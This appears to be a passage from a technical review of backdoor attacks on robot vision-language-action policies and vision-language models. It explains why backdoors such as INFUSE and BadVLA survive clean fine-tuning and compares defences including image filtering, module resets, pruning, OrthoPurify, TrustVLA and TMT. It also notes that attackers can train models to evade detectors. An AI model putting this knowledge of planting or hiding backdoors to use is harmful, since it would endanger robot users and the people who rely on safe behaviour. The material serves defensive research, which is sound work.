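When a language model always picks its highest-scoring word, fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without lowering the ASR. Suppose the attacker's word scores 6 points above the correct one, and fine-tuning cuts the gap to 1. The model still picks the attacker's word every time, so the ASR stays at 100%. If fine-tuning cuts a backdoored robot's error by the same proportion, from 6 cm to 1 cm, the gripper may well close on the object, and the ASR may fall to zero.

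Further training can also make the correct word more likely than the backdoor's word, so that the backdoor no longer shows in the text, while a robot's movement could remain slightly wrong and spoil a delicate task. The original OpenVLA chooses among 256 bins for each number in an action, which places it somewhere between a language model choosing words and a robot policy producing continuous movements.

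#### Feedback over hundreds of steps

A robot looks at the scene again after each action or short run of actions, so a trigger that stays in view gets many chances to work. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened a backdoor until it corrupts only 1% of decisions, and that these are independent. Over $n$ decisions, the chance of at least one corrupted action is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

Over 200 decisions, the chance of at least one bad action is 87%. If one bad action is enough to ruin the task, such as opening the gripper over the floor, a nearly erased backdoor would still make the robot fail most of the time. A policy that carries out 50 movements per decision makes only four decisions in 200 steps, which lowers the chance to 4%.

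A backdoor can often fail at a long malicious task even if it rarely gets a single decision wrong. If the task needs 200 correct decisions in a row and the backdoor gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task in only about 13% of trials.

Real decisions aren't independent, and feedback can help the robot recover. A robot that misses a cup may see the miss and try again, whereas a chatbot can't undo leaking a password. But one bad movement can also put the robot in positions that its demonstrations never covered, where even a clean policy does badly. The calculation mainly shows why the same amount of weakening could make a targeted robot backdoor appear to be gone while an untargeted one still appears strong.

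#### Small sets of demonstrations

Fifty demonstrations of 200 steps each contain 10,000 images, but they may all show the same few objects on the same table. Even a modest text dataset usually covers far more subjects. A narrow dataset is less likely to include anything that resembles the trigger, which should help a backdoor survive. Unlike alignment training, robot demonstrations also don't deliberately correct bad behaviour, so a robot user's fine-tuning would probably remove less of a backdoor than results like Price and colleagues' suggest.

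On the other hand, the studies of forgetting found that training repeatedly on a narrow dataset can badly damage a policy's other abilities, and a backdoor may depend on some of them. Like robot fine-tuning, the news-sorting test in *MetaBackdoor* used narrow data and no safety training, so the backdoor's partial survival there is the most relevant of the language-model results. Even so, this result supports only the prediction that a robot backdoor could lose more than half its effect and still be dangerous, which is broad enough to fit most of the robot papers' findings.

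## Finding and removing a backdoor that survived fine-tuning

A user who suspects a checkpoint usually has some clean demonstrations and a working robot, but doesn't know the trigger. The easiest case is a tampered copy of a well-known model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, point out that a defender can detect changes to public weights by comparing them with the released originals. This doesn't help if the original publisher planted the backdoor, because there is no clean original.

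### Filtering the camera image

A simple defence is to degrade each camera image before it reaches the policy, in the hope of destroying the trigger while leaving the robot able to do its task. Zhou and colleagues tried this on OpenVLA models that carried the INFUSE backdoor after clean fine-tuning. JPEG compression at 20% quality lowered the average attack success rate from 95.3% to 87.5%, and the strongest noise they added lowered it to 91.5%. The clean success rate fell from 95.0% to 90.8% with compression and to 91.5% with noise.

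Even these small drops in ASR overstate the filters' benefit, because ASR also falls when a filter makes the robot clumsier. If the clean model in the formula ran without filters, this clumsiness accounts for about half of the drop under compression and nearly all of it under noise.

*TrustVLA* repeated both tests at the same strengths on its own reproductions of BadVLA and INFUSE. The robots still failed every triggered run. On LIBERO-10, noise also cut the INFUSE model's clean success rate from 92.6% to 85.0%. A trigger object such as a mug is still recognizable in a grainy image, and a filter strong enough to hide it would probably also hide the objects the robot needs.

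Image filters are even less effective when the trigger isn't in the image. State Backdoor uses the arm's starting pose as its trigger, and Guo and colleagues found that compressing images to 50% quality left its attack success rate at 86% while significantly reducing ordinary performance.

### Resetting suspicious modules

A user can also try to repair the weights. One method compares each module with reference weights and replaces those that differ most with the reference versions. When Zhou and colleagues reset 20% of the modules this way, INFUSE's ASR fell only to 90.4%, and the clean success rate was 93.2%. *TrustVLA* reset the same share and found that ASR averaged 60.1% but varied widely between suites.

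| Suite | Clean success before reset | Clean success after reset | Triggered success after reset | ASR after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.6% | 97.6% | 77.2% | 20.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.0% | 98.0% | 61.4% | 37.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.8% | 92.6% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.6% | 89.2% | 15.0% | 83.2% |

The two papers calculate ASR differently, but this doesn't explain the gap. Applying BadVLA's formula to these results, with the clean model's scores from the INFUSE paper, still gives about 58%.

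The choice of reference weights is a more likely reason. Let $\theta_0$ be the clean base model, $\theta_\dagger$ the poisoned one and $\theta_u$ the user's model after fine-tuning. The total change is

$$\theta_u-\theta_0 = (\theta_\dagger-\theta_0) + (\theta_u-\theta_\dagger)$$

The first bracket is the attacker's change and the second is the user's. *TrustVLA* ranks modules by their distance from a clean base checkpoint, so the attacker's change counts towards the ranking, and resetting a module removes whatever the attacker stored there.

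The main text of the INFUSE paper doesn't specify the reference weights or the ranking rule. If Zhou and colleagues compared the model with the poisoned checkpoint, their ranking would reflect only the changes from the user's fine-tuning, which are smallest in the modules that INFUSE poisons. The reset would then mostly affect other modules, and would return any poisoned module it reached to its poisoned values. This explanation is consistent with an ASR that barely changes, although a different way of dividing the model into modules could also contribute.

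If this is right, the better result depends on having a clean copy of the base checkpoint, which most victims don't have. A user who had one could fine-tune it instead.

Even with clean reference weights, resetting left BadVLA's ASR at 99.9%. BadVLA hides its backdoor in the perception module and then trains the rest of the model on clean data, so the poisoned module may not have been among those that changed most.

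Zhou and colleagues also propose auditing the updates during a user's fine-tuning and looking for modules that change unusually little. They didn't test either idea. Looking for such modules would be difficult because INFUSE chooses its modules for how little they change when clean models are fine-tuned.

### Pruning quiet neurons

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. The user runs clean data through the model, removes the least active neurons and fine-tunes the remaining model.

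In *TrustVLA*'s tests, this pruning destroyed the robot's normal abilities on most suites. With no trigger in view, the pruned INFUSE models completed 0 of 500 runs on LIBERO-Spatial, 1 of 83 on LIBERO-Goal, 0 of 66 on LIBERO-10 and 77 of 179 on LIBERO-Object. They also failed every triggered run, but the ASR means little when the robot fails most runs without a trigger too. Only the LIBERO-Spatial test ran to full length, but the collapse is too large for the smaller samples to be misleading.

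Guo and colleagues pruned up to 10% of the neurons in models attacked with State Backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 90% at every pruning level, while ordinary performance declined. They say they removed neurons with large weights, so this may not be a fair test of the idea that backdoors rely on neurons with low activation.

Yang and colleagues avoided the collapse in vision-language models by limiting pruning so that performance on clean inputs fell by no more than 2.5% before the final round of fine-tuning. The remaining ASR ranged from 0% to 99.8%, depending on the attack, model and task.

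### Removing the directions a backdoor uses

The same paper tests whether a little more fine-tuning, on clean data alone, removes a backdoor. Yang and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. When the trigger appeared in an image, the model produced a set phrase. The attacker changed only the adapter, which does the same job as OpenVLA's projector. The defender then trained that adapter on 1,000 clean examples for two epochs.

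The table shows the ASR before and after this training, on two tasks: writing captions and answering questions about images.

| Attack | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99% → 98% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 7% |
| Blended | 98% → 93% | 99% → 98% | 96% → 19% | 97% → 0% |
| WaNet | 99% → 96% | 96% → 88% | 100% → 5% | 97% → 0% |
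| ISSBA | 98% → 84% | 99% → 94% | 99% → 37% | 100% → 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% → 96% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 0% |
| VLOOD | 82% → 28% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 94% |

Clean fine-tuning barely affected most of the LLaVA backdoors. It nearly eliminated five of the six backdoors in Qwen3-VL's question answering, but in those cases the model's score on clean questions fell from about 84% to between 9% and 65%, so the training seems to have damaged the model generally.

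In the LLaVA experiments, most backdoors survived even though the defender trained the layers that held them. This also complicates the most likely explanation for the conflicting results on BadVLA, which is that its backdoor survives when the projector is frozen and fades when the projector can change. However, the LLaVA training was short, and repeating a fixed phrase is a different task from controlling a robot arm.

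Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, looks for directions in the weight update that honest training wouldn't use:

1. Subtract the trusted pretrained weights from the suspect weights to get the update $\Delta W$.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps, to see which directions honest training takes.
3. Find the ten main directions of each update and measure the angles between the two sets. In LLaVA, most were within 30° of each other, but every attack also produced a direction more than 70° from anything in the honest update.
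4. Remove the part of $\Delta W$ that lies along any direction more than 50° away.

If the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions, each of length 1, the last step is

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\,D D^{\top}$$

This method cut the ASR to 0% for all six attacks on both models and both tasks. The method took 46 seconds on one GPU in a timed test. Performance on clean inputs mostly held up, although LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.2% to 61.4% under one attack. Applying the method to a LLaVA model with no backdoor lowered that score from 71.0% to 66.9%, so using it as a precaution can reduce performance.

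An and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that FlowHijack persists in robot policies because clean fine-tuning leaves its low-rank directions unchanged. In the LLaVA experiments, clean fine-tuning left at least 93% of the update's energy (its squared size) along the backdoor directions. Removing those directions disabled the backdoor completely, while removing the same number of random ones left average ASRs of 37% to 71%. These results are good evidence for the hypothesis in a related kind of model. But the energy isn't a reliable measure of danger, because fine-pruning also left at least 93% of it in place and still sometimes pushed the ASR below 1%.

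OrthoPurify hasn't been shown to work on robots. Yang and colleagues tested it on captioning, question answering and image classification. It would also be hard to use on a poisoned base checkpoint, because its first step needs trusted reference weights from before the attack. If the user subtracts the poisoned checkpoint instead, $\Delta W$ contains only the user's own clean changes, so the method can't find the backdoor.

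Using the vision-language model from which the developer built the VLA might get around this, if that model is trustworthy. But the update would then include all of the robot pretraining, and eight steps on 64 examples might be a poor guide to clean training on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations.

### Painting over the trigger while the robot runs

*TrustVLA*, from July 2026, leaves the backdoor in the weights and tries to stop the trigger from reaching it. The user needs access to the model's internal states and a set of clean runs for calibration, but no examples of the trigger. The defence then works in four steps each time the policy chooses an action:

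1. For each patch of the image, at every layer, the software estimates how much evidence the model's internal state contains for the words in its vocabulary. It converts this into an uncertainty score.
2. It combines several patterns in these scores into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold set from the clean runs.
3. After an alarm, it looks for patches that receive unusually high attention in the late layers and groups them into small regions, covering at most 6% or so of the image. It hides each region in turn. If hiding one brings the alarm score back to normal, that region is probably the trigger.
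4. It paints over the region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the policy. If no region qualifies, the system enters a fail-safe mode and doesn't guess.

The main warning sign is that uncertainty becomes too even across the image. If a patch has total evidence $E$ and the vocabulary has $V$ words, its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{V}{E+2V}$$

Suppose two patches have evidence of $V$ and $3V$, which gives uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03. The gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05, so the model distinguishes less between parts of the scene. The derivation assumes a trigger acts roughly this way. The measurements on BadVLA and INFUSE models fit that assumption, but another attack might not.

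Hiding regions one at a time is slower than relying on attention alone, but it works better. In a separate test on BadVLA, painting over whatever attracted attention restored success in 74.0% of triggered runs, while the full procedure restored it in 88.4%.

#### How well it works

The table compares *TrustVLA* with the simpler defences on the same OpenVLA models, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The INFUSE models had already been fine-tuned on clean data.

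| Defence | BadVLA: ASR | BadVLA: clean success | INFUSE: ASR | INFUSE: clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Added noise | 100% | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| Resetting 20% of modules | 99.9% | 96% | 60.1% | 94% |
| *TrustVLA* | 7.0% | 97% | 2.2% | 96% |

With *TrustVLA*, the robots backdoored with INFUSE completed 1,874 of 2,000 triggered runs, up from none. The weakest results were on LIBERO-10, where the attack success rate was 9.5% for BadVLA and 6.3% for INFUSE. Scenes there are cluttered, and a repair can easily disturb something the robot needs.

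The detector raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs of each attacked model and missed 11 of 4,000 triggered runs. This accuracy depends on adequate calibration. In a smaller test of the alarm score, 17% of clean inputs caused false alarms after calibration on five clean samples, compared with 2.5% after calibration on forty. Inputs from a new robot in a changing workshop would also vary more than those from a simulator.

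*TrustVLA* was less effective on π0.5, again against BadVLA. The remaining ASR ranged from 0.4% on LIBERO-Spatial to 24.1% on LIBERO-10. On a physical arm, the trigger cut success to 1 run in 30 on each of two tasks. The defence raised this to 15 and 24 runs out of 30, close to the 17 and 28 that the same policy achieved without the trigger.

The monitoring adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to each action query when no trigger is present, on top of about 105 milliseconds for the policy itself. With a trigger, the average delay it adds rises to 16 to 50 milliseconds. This average includes some much longer pauses, because the search for a region ran on only 3% to 8% of queries. Dividing the extra time by the share of queries that caused it gives roughly 0.4 seconds per search, which could matter for a robot that is moving quickly or holding something fragile.

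#### What it can't repair

*TrustVLA* can only repair images in which the trigger occupies a small, separate region. It isn't designed to recover when the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image or a phrase in the instruction, and painting over pixels can't correct a starting pose that acts as the trigger. If the trigger is also the object the robot has to pick up, removing it from the image ruins the task. In these cases *TrustVLA* is meant to stop the robot, which it can do only if its alarm goes off.

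An attacker who knows about the defence might also train a model to look normal to it. *TrustVLA* still detected all the triggered runs in two small tests of this, with 50 such runs in each, but it does not claim to be robust against adaptive attackers.

Bera, an earlier defence from some of the same researchers, also repairs images without retraining the policy (Li, Fu and colleagues, *When Attention Betrays*, 2026). It looks for image patches that are both statistically unusual and the focus of attention in deep layers, then reconstructs them. Unlike *TrustVLA*, Bera doesn't hide each region to check whether that region caused the abnormal state.

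#### Monitoring tasks the detector hasn't seen

Detectors calibrated on one set of tasks may flag a new task as an attack. *TMT* (2026) addresses this with a detector that learns from clean runs what the inputs to the backbone normally look like and how they normally change from one layer to the next. The paper fits the detector on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tests it on the rest.

It detected 100% of triggered BadVLA runs, but only 83.4% for GoBA, which redirects the robot to another goal, and 73.6% for DropVLA, which makes the robot open its gripper. These were the best or joint-best results among eleven methods, including *TrustVLA*. It raised false alarms in 8.6% of clean runs with the GoBA model and in under 1% with the other two. Targeted attacks such as GoBA and DropVLA may be harder to detect because each movement can look reasonable on its own.

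Another practical drawback is that *TMT* may work best only after the robot has already misbehaved. Its second part, which provides most of the coverage on new tasks for the two targeted attacks, chooses which layers to watch only after the first part has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and unusual changes between layers have confirmed it as a backdoor incident. The evaluation doesn't include INFUSE.

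### Changing the fine-tuning itself

Monitoring has to continue for as long as the robot operates, so it would be better to train the backdoor out. *TMT* shows that this can work when the defender has the trigger. The method keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned policy, $\pi$, and trains a second copy, $\pi_\psi$, on matching pairs of scenes. One scene, $o$, is ordinary, and the other, $\tilde o$, is the same except for the trigger. With instruction $u$, the new copy minimises

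$$\lVert \pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2$$

The first term preserves the policy's ordinary behaviour. The second trains the policy to act in a triggered scene as it would without the trigger, which ordinary clean fine-tuning never does. The success rate with the trigger present rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and the success rate without it changed by at most 2.2%. The method doesn't need a separate clean model, because the poisoned policy already behaves correctly in ordinary scenes.

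A user who doesn't know the trigger could perhaps identify it with a detector. If *TrustVLA* kept painting over the same purple block, the user could record pairs of scenes with and without that block and retrain the policy on them. This is a proposal, and it would work only after the trigger had appeared at least once.

#### Adding varied objects

Another proposal is to scatter unrelated objects around the workspace while recording demonstrations. If one of them resembles the trigger, the correct actions in those recordings will push against the backdoor. Suppose the user records 50 demonstrations and places three objects in each, chosen at random from 100 kinds. If the trigger is one of those kinds, the chance that it appears at least once is

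$$1-\left(1-\frac{3}{100}\right)^{50} \approx 78\%$$

The trigger object would appear in only 1.5 demonstrations on average, which may be too few to erase a strong backdoor. Using six objects in each demonstration would double that number, but the extra clutter might make the task harder to learn. Pasting objects into existing recordings would take less work than making new ones, although a pasted mug might not activate the same features as a real one.

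The fine-tuning demonstrations would have to vary more than the objects. Including ordinary mugs gives limited protection against a backdoor triggered only by an upside-down mug, and it wouldn't help against State Backdoor, which is triggered by the arm's starting pose. The equivalent measure for that attack is to start demonstrations from many different poses. Guo and colleagues found that a watermark version of their backdoor survived light fine-tuning but gradually faded with more, so longer training on varied poses seems worth testing. Good results on clean scenes wouldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone.

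#### Training the backbone more

INFUSE puts its backdoor in parts of the model that ordinary fine-tuning changes little, so a user could try to remove it by unfreezing the backbone, training all of its weights or raising its learning rate. None of the defence tests described here used these methods against INFUSE. On OpenVLA's Franka tasks, full fine-tuning achieved about the same success as LoRA, so updating every weight need not hurt performance on the user's own tasks, though it requires far more memory.

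Training the backbone more without more varied data could still miss the backdoor. If the clean images produce no error signal in the directions that the trigger uses, a higher learning rate mainly makes the other changes larger. Those larger changes could erode the backdoor by disturbing the features it depends on, but the robot's useful skills depend on many of the same features. In Qwen3-VL's question answering, training removed the backdoor but also ruined the model's ordinary performance. A user who tries stronger training should therefore also test the policy on tasks outside the new demonstrations, where damage to its general skills is most likely to show.
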